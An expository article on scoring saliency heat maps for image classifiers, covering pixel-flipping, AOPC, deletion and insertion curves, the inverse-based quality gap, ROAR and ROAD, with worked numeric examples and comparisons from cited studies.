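# Pixel-flipping and entropy as scores for saliency explanations

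## Heat maps and why they need a score

A saliency explanation is a heat map that shows how much each pixel of an image contributed to one output of a model. Researchers use these maps to find out what an image classifier relied on, such as whether it recognised a bird by its crest or by the branch underneath. Dozens of methods produce heat maps, and they often disagree about the same image and model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked importance in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

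People need a way to tell better heat maps from worse ones, and two scores are in common use. Pixel-flipping removes pixels from most to least relevant and records how fast the model's output falls. Entropy measures how tightly the relevance clusters on a few pixels. The main appeal of both scores is that they don't require a correct heat map for comparison, since nobody has one for ordinary photographs.

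### One image, one class, one map

VGG16 is a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns one score per class. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025) explain its output for the class "sulphur-crested cockatoo" in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*. The explanation is a heat map, an array of 50,176 numbers that give the relevance of each pixel. In most methods, a negative number means that the pixel counted against the class. The class whose score the map explains is called the target class. It is usually the class that the model predicted for the photograph, but it can be any other class.

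A heat map shows which pixels count for or against a class, and these can include pixels outside the object. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a handwritten 3. A map that highlights only the strokes locates the digit but misses the blank gaps on the left that help distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. When Samek and colleagues computed a map for the class 9 on an image of a 3, the upper-left gap got negative relevance because a 9 would close its loop there. The lower-left gap got positive relevance because a 9 has no stroke there either.

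### Why there is no correct map

If we had a correct heat map, we could score any other heat map by its distance from it. The outline of the cockatoo may not be the correct map, because a heat map should show what the model uses to classify the image, which may not be the bird. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) gives the example of a tumour classifier for X-rays where every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The model learns to classify by the cross, so a heat map that highlights the cross is correct, even though a doctor who expects to see a tumour will call it wrong.

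*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that people use "ground truth" in two senses. It can mean whatever produced the label in the world, here the tumour, or whatever influenced the model's output, here the cross. An explanation should match the cross, but an annotator who marks up the X-ray can only show where the tumour is.

A heat map can look right without showing what the model used. Brain lesions stand out from the surrounding tissue in a scan, and *Feature salience* (2026) argues that such conspicuous structures may account for many seemingly convincing results. A method that mostly traces visually striking features would highlight the lesion whether or not the model used it.

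In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) looked for an empirical test that could separate three possible reasons for an odd-looking map, but found none. The model may have learned something odd, the explanation method may be at fault, or, when the test alters the image, the model may be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training data. They turned instead to axioms, formal properties that every method ought to satisfy.

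Axioms help, but they do not determine a unique heat map. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model of two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1). Their method compares the input with a baseline that stands for "nothing there". With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets a relevance of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both answers are correct for their baselines, so there is no single correct map until someone decides what counts as the absence of a pixel.

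Artificial images are a partial exception to the lack of ground truth. Domeniconi and colleagues, who call ground truth for real images "fundamentally ill-defined", pasted circles, squares and triangles onto busy cartoon backgrounds. Because every class had the same mix of backgrounds, their models could only have reached their accuracy of about 99% by using the shapes. Treating the whole shape as the correct map is still an assumption, since a network might tell a triangle from a circle by one corner.

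### How the methods make their maps

The simplest method is the gradient. If $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $x$, the relevance of pixel $i$ is $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. The maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) say in *SmoothGrad* that nobody can tell in advance whether this noise is part of how the network decides or something superficial. The gradient can also miss features that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

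Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a linear model, this product is exactly the pixel's contribution to the score. But Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, the heat map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this $n$ times and averages:

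$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the gradient map and the noise level $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses similar settings, with 64 copies and a noise level of 0.15. When $s$ is close to zero, the result is still the speckled gradient map. As $s$ grows, the speckle fades, but Maess and colleagues found that the maps also become less specific to the target class.

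Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and moves in a straight line to the real image $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the change in the pixel:

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The relevances then add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. For the function that goes flat, with 0 as the baseline, the method gives the input a relevance of 1, whereas the gradient gave 0.

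Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score at the output and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. At each neuron it splits the relevance among the neuron's inputs according to what they contributed, so that the total stays the same. In the version that matters most here, a parameter gamma ($\gamma$) gives extra weight to positive contributions. Input $j$ gets this share of the relevance of neuron $k$:

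$$\frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of the input, $w_{jk}$ is the weight between the two, and $w_{jk}^+$ is that weight if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Raising gamma reduces the large, cancelling relevance values that appear as grain in the finished map. Suppose two inputs contribute +10 and −9 to a neuron, for a total of 1. With $\gamma = 0$, one unit of relevance is split into shares of 10 and −9, and the same thing can happen again in the next layer down. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the shares are 3.25 and −2.25. In the VGG16 maps of Maess and colleagues, $\gamma = 0.005$ gives a noisy, irregular picture, while $\gamma = 0.3$ gives a smooth one that may no longer pick out features of the target class. They place the "sweet spot" at 0.04, where the map has little noise and still depends on the class.

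Shapley value sampling comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. The method removes pixels one at a time in random order, measures how much the model's score changes at each removal, and averages the changes over many orders. Computing the exact value would require the model's output for every possible subset of pixels. Sampling takes less computation but is still slow. Maess and colleagues used 25 rounds of removal on digits of 28 by 28 pixels and left the method out for ImageNet.

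Grad-CAM works with the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, that layer often has a grid of only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, as Domeniconi and colleagues note, so the map consists of soft blobs. RISE needs no gradients. It hides random parts of the image many times, and a pixel's relevance is roughly the average class score over the trials in which that pixel stayed visible.

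### What people want from a map

The vocabulary for judging maps is inconsistent. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found papers that use one word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity. "Sensitivity" is especially confusing. Subhash and colleagues use it to mean that the map changes when the image changes slightly, which is usually a fault, but Maess and colleagues use it to mean that the map changes when the target class changes, which is a virtue.

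Four properties matter for the two scores. *Faithfulness* is how well a heat map reflects what the model used, rather than what a person would expect. *Low complexity* means the map highlights few pixels and looks orderly, so a reader can take it in. *Stability* means the map is free of noise unrelated to the prediction. *Target sensitivity* is how much the map changes when it explains a different class. Smilkov and colleagues check this last property on images with two objects. In a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should mostly highlight the monkey, and the map for "spoon" should mostly highlight the spoon.

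A method cannot simply maximise all four. Maess and colleagues give the extreme case of a map that assigns every pixel the same relevance. It contains no noise, but it is the same for the monkey and the spoon. Low complexity also differs from faithfulness because it concerns the reader more than the model. Subhash and colleagues contrast a patient who needs a short list of things to change with a scientist studying protein interactions, who would accept a long list with some false leads to avoid missing anything.

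### Two scores from one paper

Samek and colleagues believed in 2015 that they were the first to ask how to grade heat maps objectively. They used the model's own output instead of trying to imitate human judgement. Their main test replaces the regions that a map ranks highest with random values and measures how far the class score drops. The inventors of LRP had earlier run a version of this test on images with binary pixels, and Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs. They also wanted maps to be "as sparse and non-random as possible", so they measured each map's complexity by its entropy and compressed file size, but called complexity an "auxiliary" criterion.

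Both criteria put LRP ahead of the gradient and of deconvolution, an older method that also works backwards through the network. This is weak evidence that the two criteria measure the same thing, because the comparison covers only three kinds of method and all five authors had also worked on the original LRP paper. But they argued, reasonably, that the removal test depends only on how a map ranks the regions and does not inherently favor LRP.

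Ten years later, Maess and colleagues still compute both scores, using the removal test to judge faithfulness and entropy to detect noise and judge how readable a map is. But the 2015 paper already gives a reason to doubt that a good map always has low entropy. Samek and colleagues wanted sparse maps, yet they also wrote that the evidence for a class need not sit in one place, and that in cluttered scenes it may be almost everywhere. A faithful map of such an image would be spread out and would score badly on entropy.

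## How the pixel-flipping score is computed

The test takes an image, a model and a heat map for one target class, and it runs as follows:

1. Sort the pixels by relevance, from highest to lowest.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record its output for the target class.
3. Replace the top-ranked pixels with something uninformative, such as black or random noise.
4. Run the model on the damaged image and record the output again.
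5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next pixels in the ranking, without restoring the earlier ones, until a chosen share of the image is gone.
6. Plot the outputs against the share removed and take the area under the curve.

If the heat map ranks the important pixels first, the output falls early and the area is small. The map is used only in step 1, to set the order of the pixels.

### The formulas and a four-pixel example

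Let $f$ be the model's output for the target class, $x^{(0)}$ the intact image and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ of $L$ removal steps. The area under the pixel-flipping curve (PF-AUC) is the average output along the way:

$$\text{PF-AUC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(k)})$$

Samek and colleagues measured the area over the curve instead. Their score, AOPC, is the average drop from the original output, which they then average over all images:

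$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) = f(x^{(0)}) - \text{PF-AUC}$$

The original output doesn't depend on the heat map, so for a given image and removal procedure, the map with the lowest PF-AUC always has the highest AOPC.

Take an image with four pixels and a model that adds up their contributions, which are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Removing a pixel sets its contribution to 0.

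| Order of removal | Outputs | PF-AUC | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Reversed: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Average over all orders | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Every removal order has a PF-AUC between 4.0 and 6.0, so even a perfect map scores well above zero. Software that joins the points with straight lines and measures the area under them gives limits of 3.75 and 6.25 instead. This doesn't change which map scores best as long as removal continues to the end, because all curves for an image then share their first and last points.

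### From flipped digits to noisy squares

The name "pixel-flipping" comes from an experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Pixel values ranged from −1 for white to 1 for black, and nearly all were close to −1 or 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 turned black into white or white into black.

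The researchers flipped pixels in the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set and plotted the mean prediction for the correct digit. The prediction fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first, and slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. It also fell fast when they flipped only high-relevance pixels outside the pen strokes, and the threes turned into eights. This is good evidence that the network used the blank gaps in a 3.

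Flipping a pixel removes its evidence and adds evidence in the opposite direction. If the four-pixel model is linear, so that a contribution changes sign when its pixel does, flipping in the correct order takes the output from 10 to 2, −4, −8 and −10. The researchers used this effect to push images towards a wrong class, computing heat maps for that class and flipping the pixels that counted most against it. At some intermediate percentages of flips, the network classified the threes as eights. Pushing fours towards nine raised the prediction for nine only moderately.

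They called this analysis "semi-quantitative", and the flipping section reports curves but no area computed from them. They also acknowledged that digits mildly favour their method, since a classifier can learn such shapes well. Photographs pose a further problem because a pixel in them has no obvious opposite. A grey box will hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek and colleagues divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares with the heat map and replaced them one after another with values drawn uniformly at random. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the class score, so they did not want to rely on one kind of replacement. Each square covered 0.157% of the image, and they replaced 100 squares, or 15.7%. They repeated the process 10 times to average out the noise.

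They did this for 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ILSVRC2012 (the ImageNet competition set) and two scene collections, SUN397 and MIT Places. This comes to about five million damaged images for each heat-map method on each dataset. They report that two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation. The maps explained whatever class the model predicted, so the test needed no correct labels.

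LRP scored best on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution and then the gradient. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than removing squares in random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier having been trained on MIT Places. The SUN397 images were unlike its training data, so the gradient there may describe a part of the function that training never shaped properly. This fits the results on MIT Places, where the same classifier's gradient maps beat random order, at least early in the curve. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

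The test also works on models other than neural networks. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, applied it to Fisher vector classifiers, an older kind of model that summarises the local features of an image in one long vector. They replaced those features with random draws from the classifier's own statistical model of such features. Besides the area, they reported how often the prediction changed sign at some point during removal. This number is easier to interpret than the area because a sign change means the classifier's decision changed.

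### Deletion and insertion curves

Many later papers use the deletion and insertion scores from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion score is PF-AUC with particular settings. Each step sets the next $N$ pixels to zero and records the probability of the predicted class, until the whole image is zero. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most relevant first, until the image is complete. A good map should make the probability rise quickly during insertion, so a larger area under the curve is better.

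They used blur for insertion because the shape of a region revealed on a plain canvas can mislead the model. An oval patch, for example, might look like a balloon. Blur avoids hard edges and still hides most of the detail. They found blur too weak for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, another image classifier, Petsiuk and colleagues got these results:

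| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

The sliding-window method covers one square of the image at a time and records how the classifier's output changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the image. RISE, which did best on both scores, was developed by the group that ran the comparison.

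Deletion and insertion don't always agree. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090 as the heat maps became sharper, but insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper favors deletion because its curve starts at the real image, so the early measurements come from images close to it, whereas insertion starts from an artificial image, which in that paper is plain black.

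### Choices that change the number

"Pixel-flipping" can refer to quite different calculations, which vary, for example, in how much of the image they remove at each step. Removing the pixels of a VGG16 image one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the model for a single heat map, so most researchers remove pixels in batches or blocks. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) works with coarse maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, and masks the area under one cell of the map at each step, which takes 49 steps for a 7 by 7 grid.

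Another choice is which output to record. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The original MNIST paper plotted both for its example digits. Unlike a logit, a probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, and it barely changes while one class has a much higher logit than the rest.

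We can see this in the four-pixel model by treating its output as a logit and adding a rival class whose logit stays at 0. Removing pixels in the correct order then gives probabilities of about 1.00, 1.00, 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.84. The reversed order has a mean of 0.90. These scores are nearly equal, whereas the logit scores for the same two orders, the best and worst possible, were 4.0 and 6.0. Removing a pixel can also raise the target class's probability if it lowers a rival's logit more than the target's. *TimeREISE* (2022), which applies deletion and insertion to time series, computes the area from classification accuracy instead of logits or probabilities.

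The researcher must also decide when to stop removing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues remove all of them. Samek and colleagues stopped after 15.7% of the image because they cared about the highly relevant regions, not how a map orders the rest. If we stop the four-pixel test after two removals, PF-AUC is 6.33 for the correct order and 8.67 for the reverse, compared with 4.0 and 6.0 for the full curve. Two maps that rank the top two pixels identically would then tie, even if one of them ranks the other two wrongly.

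A difference between maps may also appear in only part of the curve. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) computed LRP maps for many randomly varied copies of a network and kept a value near the bottom of each pixel's range. The resulting maps identified the most relevant pixels better than ordinary LRP, especially in the first 12% of flipped pixels. The area under the curve for the whole image would make that advantage look smaller.

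Without normalisation, an image with an original output of 20 can influence the average twice as much as an image with an output of 10. Gomez and colleagues divide each curve by its highest value, which turns 4.0 and 6.0 in the four-pixel example into 0.4 and 0.6. The highest value is usually the original output, but it may come later if removing some pixels raises the target class's output.

Finally, papers average over different numbers of images. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images per dataset, while Bykov and colleagues used 1,000 digits and 300 ImageNet photographs from ten classes. The reported uncertainty may also cover only one source of variation. For VGG16, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.0980 for RISE, with a standard deviation of 0.0025, and 0.1014 for LIME. The standard deviation comes from three runs with different random masks, so it doesn't measure how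 much the gap between the two methods would change with other photographs.

These choices make it risky to compare scores from different papers. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.123, while Gomez and colleagues report 0.029. The second score comes from bird photographs, with one cell masked per step and normalised curves, so it doesn't mean that Grad-CAM explains birds four times as well. The choice of what replaces the removed pixels can also affect the results, even within a single study.

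### What a raw area leaves out

A PF-AUC score can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores that other orders would get on the same image. For example, 4.0 is the best possible score in the four-pixel model. But in a model where all four pixels contribute 2, every order gives outputs of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, so every heat map gets 4.0, including a random one.

The raw score can vary widely between datasets, even for the same explanation method. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports deletion scores, averaged over 100 images per dataset, of 0.120 on MNIST and 0.014 on ImageNet for a version of LRP. Part of the gap may come from the number of classes, because a model reduced to guessing gives each class a probability of about 0.1 when there are ten classes and about 0.001 when there are a thousand.

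The score also depends on the model. Samek and colleagues tracked a network during training and found that AOPC rose along with its accuracy, so a higher score may reflect a better network instead of a better explanation method. This relationship doesn't always hold across different networks. In Petsiuk and colleagues' results for deletion, all four methods did better on VGG16 than on ResNet50, the stronger classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues write that their scores are better for ResNet50, but their table supports this only for insertion.

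The usual remedy is to score a random order too, and Samek and colleagues plotted all their results relative to one. A single random order can be lucky or unlucky, however, and averaging many of them takes many more model runs. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose comparing the map with its own reverse. If $q(e)$ is the score of heat map $e$, with higher meaning better, and $e^{\text{inv}}$ is the same map with its ranking turned upside down, their quality gap estimate is

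$$\text{QGE} = q(e) - q(e^{\text{inv}})$$

AOPC is calculated from only two curves. In the four-pixel example, the correct map scores 6 − 4 = 2 and the reversed map scores −2. When all pixels contribute equally, every map correctly scores 0, because no order is better than another.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues checked every possible order of the variables in two small data tables, one with 10 variables (3,628,800 orders) and one with 9 (362,880 orders). They report that QGE is centred on zero, which must be true because every order has a reverse with exactly the opposite QGE. This centring is useful because a positive value then suggests a map that is better than average.

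In an additive model, QGE always ranks maps in the same order as the raw score, because the scores of a map and its reverse add up to a constant. In a real network the pixels interact, so the two rankings agree only partly. On the 10-variable data, QGE put 85% of pairs of maps in the same order as the raw score. Subtracting the average score of random orders needed more than six random samples to do as well.

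That comparison makes QGE look somewhat better than it is. The random baseline can change the ranking only if each map gets its own random draws. Someone comparing several maps of one image can use the same random orders for all of them, which subtracts the same number from every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. QGE is more attractive when there is only one map to judge and each curve takes a lot of compute.

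The benefit also depends on the size of the removed pieces. On ImageNet with blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, QGE improved the rank correlation with the raw score by 0.11 to 0.15, depending on the model, compared with a single random order. With individual pixels, the improvement was only 0.02 to 0.04. Both results come from ranking 10,000 random orders per image, not maps from actual explanation methods. Eiras-Franco and colleagues defend the use of random orders by pointing to the small datasets, where QGE's advantage grew for the better orders.

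### Which direction is better

Papers differ on whether a high or low score is good, so the direction needs checking before reading a table of results. Eiras-Franco and colleagues also call their main score "Pixel-Flipping", but they *keep* the most relevant features and set the rest to zero. In the four-pixel example, keeping the top 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels gives outputs of 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10 for the correct map. The average is 6.0, which is the best possible score on this test but would be the worst possible PF-AUC. Higher scores are also better when a test removes the least relevant pixels first, because with a good map the output should stay high for as long as possible.

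| Score | What happens to the image | Better |
|---|---|---|
| PF-AUC, including the deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues | Most relevant pixels disappear first | Lower |
| Deletion area (DAUC) in Gomez and colleagues | Most relevant cells disappear first | Lower |
| AOPC in Samek and colleagues | Most relevant squares disappear first | Higher |
| Insertion score of Petsiuk and colleagues | Most relevant pixels return first | Higher |
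| Pixel-flipping in Eiras-Franco and colleagues | Most relevant features stay longest | Higher |

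## What pixel-flipping rewards, and how the removal method changes the result

Pixel-flipping assumes that if removing a pixel lowers the model's output, the pixel was evidence for the target class. But the output can also fall because removal makes the image look unnatural, like a cockatoo covered in thousands of black dots, even when plenty of evidence is left in it. Researchers call such images "out of distribution", meaning that they are unlike the images the model was trained on. PF-AUC does not separate the drop caused by lost evidence from the drop caused by unnatural images.

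The removal method would matter even without this problem. Take a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and replace pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$. The output drops by

$$w_i (x_i - r_i)$$

so the best removal order ranks pixels by this amount. Suppose two pixels have weights 2 and 3 and values 0.6 and 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Replacing them with black lowers the output by 1.2 and 1.5, so the pixel with weight 3 should go first. Replacing them with a grey of 0.4 lowers it by 0.4 and 0.3, so the pixel with weight 2 should go first. Each order is correct for its own removal method.

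Pixel-flipping therefore favours maps that rank each pixel by how much it adds to the output compared with its replacement value. The plain gradient ranks pixels by $w_i$ alone. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue that pixel-flipping is the wrong test for such a map, even in a linear model. They also object to curves that track accuracy instead of the target class's score. Removing a pixel that supports the target class and a rival class equally can lower the target's score a lot without changing the prediction.

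### Random dots against heat maps

Wang and Wang looked for the out-of-distribution effect by including a random masking order in a comparison of heat maps on ImageNet. A random order contains no information about the model, so it should come last. But when they masked individual pixels, the output of VGG16 at first fell faster under the random order than under Grad-CAM. This advantage faded as they masked more of the image.

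The real methods also split into two groups. The gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals) scored better than Grad-CAM and two other methods. The top pixels of the first three are scattered over the image like random dots, while those of the other three form solid regions.

To separate the effect of scattering the masked pixels from the effect of their relevance, Wang and Wang took the top $N$ pixels of a Grad-CAM map and masked $n$ of them at random. $N$ ranged from 15,000 to 30,000, or roughly 30% to 60% of the image. When $n$ is well below $N$, the mask consists of scattered dots over the region that Grad-CAM highlights, and it becomes the same as Grad-CAM's own mask when $n$ reaches $N$.

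These clouds lowered the output faster than the fully random order or Grad-CAM's order, and their lead over Grad-CAM was largest when about half of the $N$ pixels were masked. At that point, around half of the masked pixels come from the lower-ranked half of the region. If Grad-CAM ranks pixels well and only lost evidence counts, masking this mix should lower the output less than masking the top-ranked half. It lowered the output more, so scatter seems to have an effect of its own. The fully random order also scatters its dots, but it puts many on the background and lowered the output more slowly than the clouds, which suggests that location matters too.

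Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not change how isolated the pixels were without also changing which area they covered, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effects of the two. A cloud of dots touches the whole highlighted region, while a solid mask of the same size leaves part of it intact, so the cloud may also destroy more real evidence.

Gomez and colleagues ran 100 bird photographs through deletion and insertion on a ResNet50 and recorded the network's internal representation of each damaged image. They plotted these with 500 intact test images using UMAP, which places similar representations close together on a two-dimensional plot. Once 40% of an image was black, its point lay well away from the intact images. Blurred images stayed somewhat closer, probably because blur preserves the coarse structure.

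Gomez and colleagues masked whole cells of the map, so solid patches also produce unfamiliar images. But a bird classifier should respond differently to a photograph without its bird, however realistic the removal, and the plot can't show how much of the distance is due to the missing bird. They make a similar point: classifiers are meant for images that contain an object, and the deletion test removes it.

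Random pixel orders can still score better than real heat maps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares the two on 198 images from WM-811K, a dataset of semiconductor wafer maps. For the network DenseNet121, the random order got a deletion score of 0.508 and the heat map 0.544, where lower is better. For ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the random order got 0.480 and the heat map 0.221. The large gap for ViT-Tiny is good evidence that its heat map highlights pixels the network relies on. The DenseNet121 result is harder to interpret, because it could come from a poor heat map or from an unfair advantage that the score gives to removing scattered pixels.

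### Single pixels and solid patches

Removing single pixels is most likely to favour scattered maps near the start of the curve, when the replacement contrasts with the surrounding pixels and the model was not trained on images with such speckle. A method that produces grainy maps can then get a good PF-AUC partly because of the grain. Stopping the test early makes this worse because it keeps only the early part of the curve, where Wang and Wang found the effect strongest.

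Patch removal shifts the advantage to coarse maps. To rank patches, the test combines the relevances inside each one, usually by averaging. If half the pixels in a patch have a relevance of +5 and the other half −5, the patch averages 0 and ranks the same as empty background. Averaging loses almost nothing from a Grad-CAM map, because the map hardly varies within a small patch.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) show how much this cancellation can lower a score. They divided each image into 25 pieces and averaged the relevances in each piece. Gradient × Input scored 0.05 on their measure, where higher is better and a random map gets 0. It scored 0.19 when they took absolute values before averaging. The method and the model were the same, so most of the original map's poor result came from positive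 and negative relevances cancelling out.

AOPC removes squares and the deletion score removes individual pixels, so they can favour different maps. The gradient came last when Samek and colleagues removed squares, but it was among the best methods when Wang and Wang removed single pixels. The studies also used different networks and compared the gradient with different methods, so the size of the removed pieces may not fully explain the difference.

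### When two pixels hold the same evidence

Pixel-flipping has another problem that no removal method can fix. Suppose a model outputs 10 if at least one of two pixels, A and B, is present, and 0 if both are removed. Removing either pixel alone doesn't change the output, even though both are relevant. The Shapley value gives each pixel 5, half the credit.

Now add a pixel C that always contributes 2, so that the intact image has an output of 12. One map splits the credit between A and B, and another gives it all to A. The two maps get these scores:

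| Relevance of A, B, C | Outputs, most relevant first | PF-AUC (lower is better) | Outputs, least relevant first | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2 | 12, 12, 2, 0 | 6.5 | 12, 10, 10, 0 | 8.0 |
| 10, 0, 2 | 12, 12, 10, 0 | 8.5 | 12, 12, 10, 0 | 8.5 |

Removing the most relevant pixels first favours the map that splits the credit between the two copies of the evidence, because the output collapses only when both are gone. The map that credits A alone does better when the least relevant pixels are removed first, because one copy is enough to keep the output high. If the test stops after one removal, a map that ranks C first scores higher than both, even though C matters least.

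Wang and Wang trace this to pixel-flipping's assumption that each pixel acts independently of the others, which is true only of additive models. Photographs violate this assumption because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Removing an isolated dot should therefore destroy little evidence when the pixels around it are intact, so a sharp early fall in the random-dot result is more likely to come from the speckle than from lost evidence.

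### Retraining the model or filling the gaps

ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, was an early response to the out-of-distribution problem. It removes the pixels ranked most relevant from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the damaged images and measures how much accuracy falls. This makes the damaged images in-distribution for the new model. Several well-known saliency methods did hardly better than random rankings on this test.

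ROAR tests a different model from the one that the heat maps explain, though. Sakowicz (2022) points out in a master's thesis, *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, that ROAR measures how much a model loses its ability to learn a class, not its ability to recognise it. If the original model used feature A and ignored an equally informative feature B, a map that highlights A is correct. But a new model trained without A can learn from B and lose no accuracy, so the correct map scores poorly. ROAR also needs a new model for every share of pixels removed, and it can't score the map of a single image.

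ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the original model. It makes the removal less conspicuous by replacing each removed pixel with a linear estimate from the surrounding pixels plus a little noise. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD because ROAR takes too much computation and ordinary insertion and deletion introduce artefacts.

Filling in removed pixels from their surroundings should take away much of the advantage of scattered dots, but it may overcorrect. An isolated pixel is easy to estimate from its neighbours, so ROAD may put back most of the evidence it has just removed, which it can't do for a large solid region. A map that correctly marks scattered pixels as relevant could then score badly because removing them hardly changed the image.

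*H-Sets* removes pixels only from most to least relevant, citing the original ROAD paper's finding that both orders give the same results. Assuming this in general is risky, because the two orders can favour different maps whenever evidence is redundant, as with A and B. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports ROAD in both orders.

### Forty set-ups and their rankings

Blücher and colleagues made the most thorough study of how much these choices matter. They compared five removal methods, which replace a piece of the image with:

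- the mean colour of the dataset;
- the corresponding pixels of a random training image;
- one colour drawn from the image itself;
- a filling that an ordinary inpainting algorithm (from the software library cv2) computes from the surrounding pixels;
- new content from a diffusion model, a generative network that paints something plausible into the gap.

The results for three heat-map methods show the problem. "Saliency" here means the absolute value of the gradient. The best method comes first:

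| Removal method | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, Saliency | LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion | LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, Saliency |

Integrated Gradients always ranks either first or last. Switching either the removal method or the order of removal reverses its position. Anyone trying to promote or discredit it could therefore find a standard test that gave the result they wanted.

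Blücher and colleagues wanted to know which removal methods the model could cope with, so they defined the reference-out-of-model-scope score (R-OMS). It is the probability that the model still gives to its original prediction after random pieces have gone. If $\text{AUC}[\pi]$ is the area under the curve for removal order $\pi$, the average score over all orders is

$$\overline{\text{R-OMS}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{AUC}[\pi]\right]$$

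This is the PF-AUC of a random heat map. A high value means the model can still use what remains of the image.

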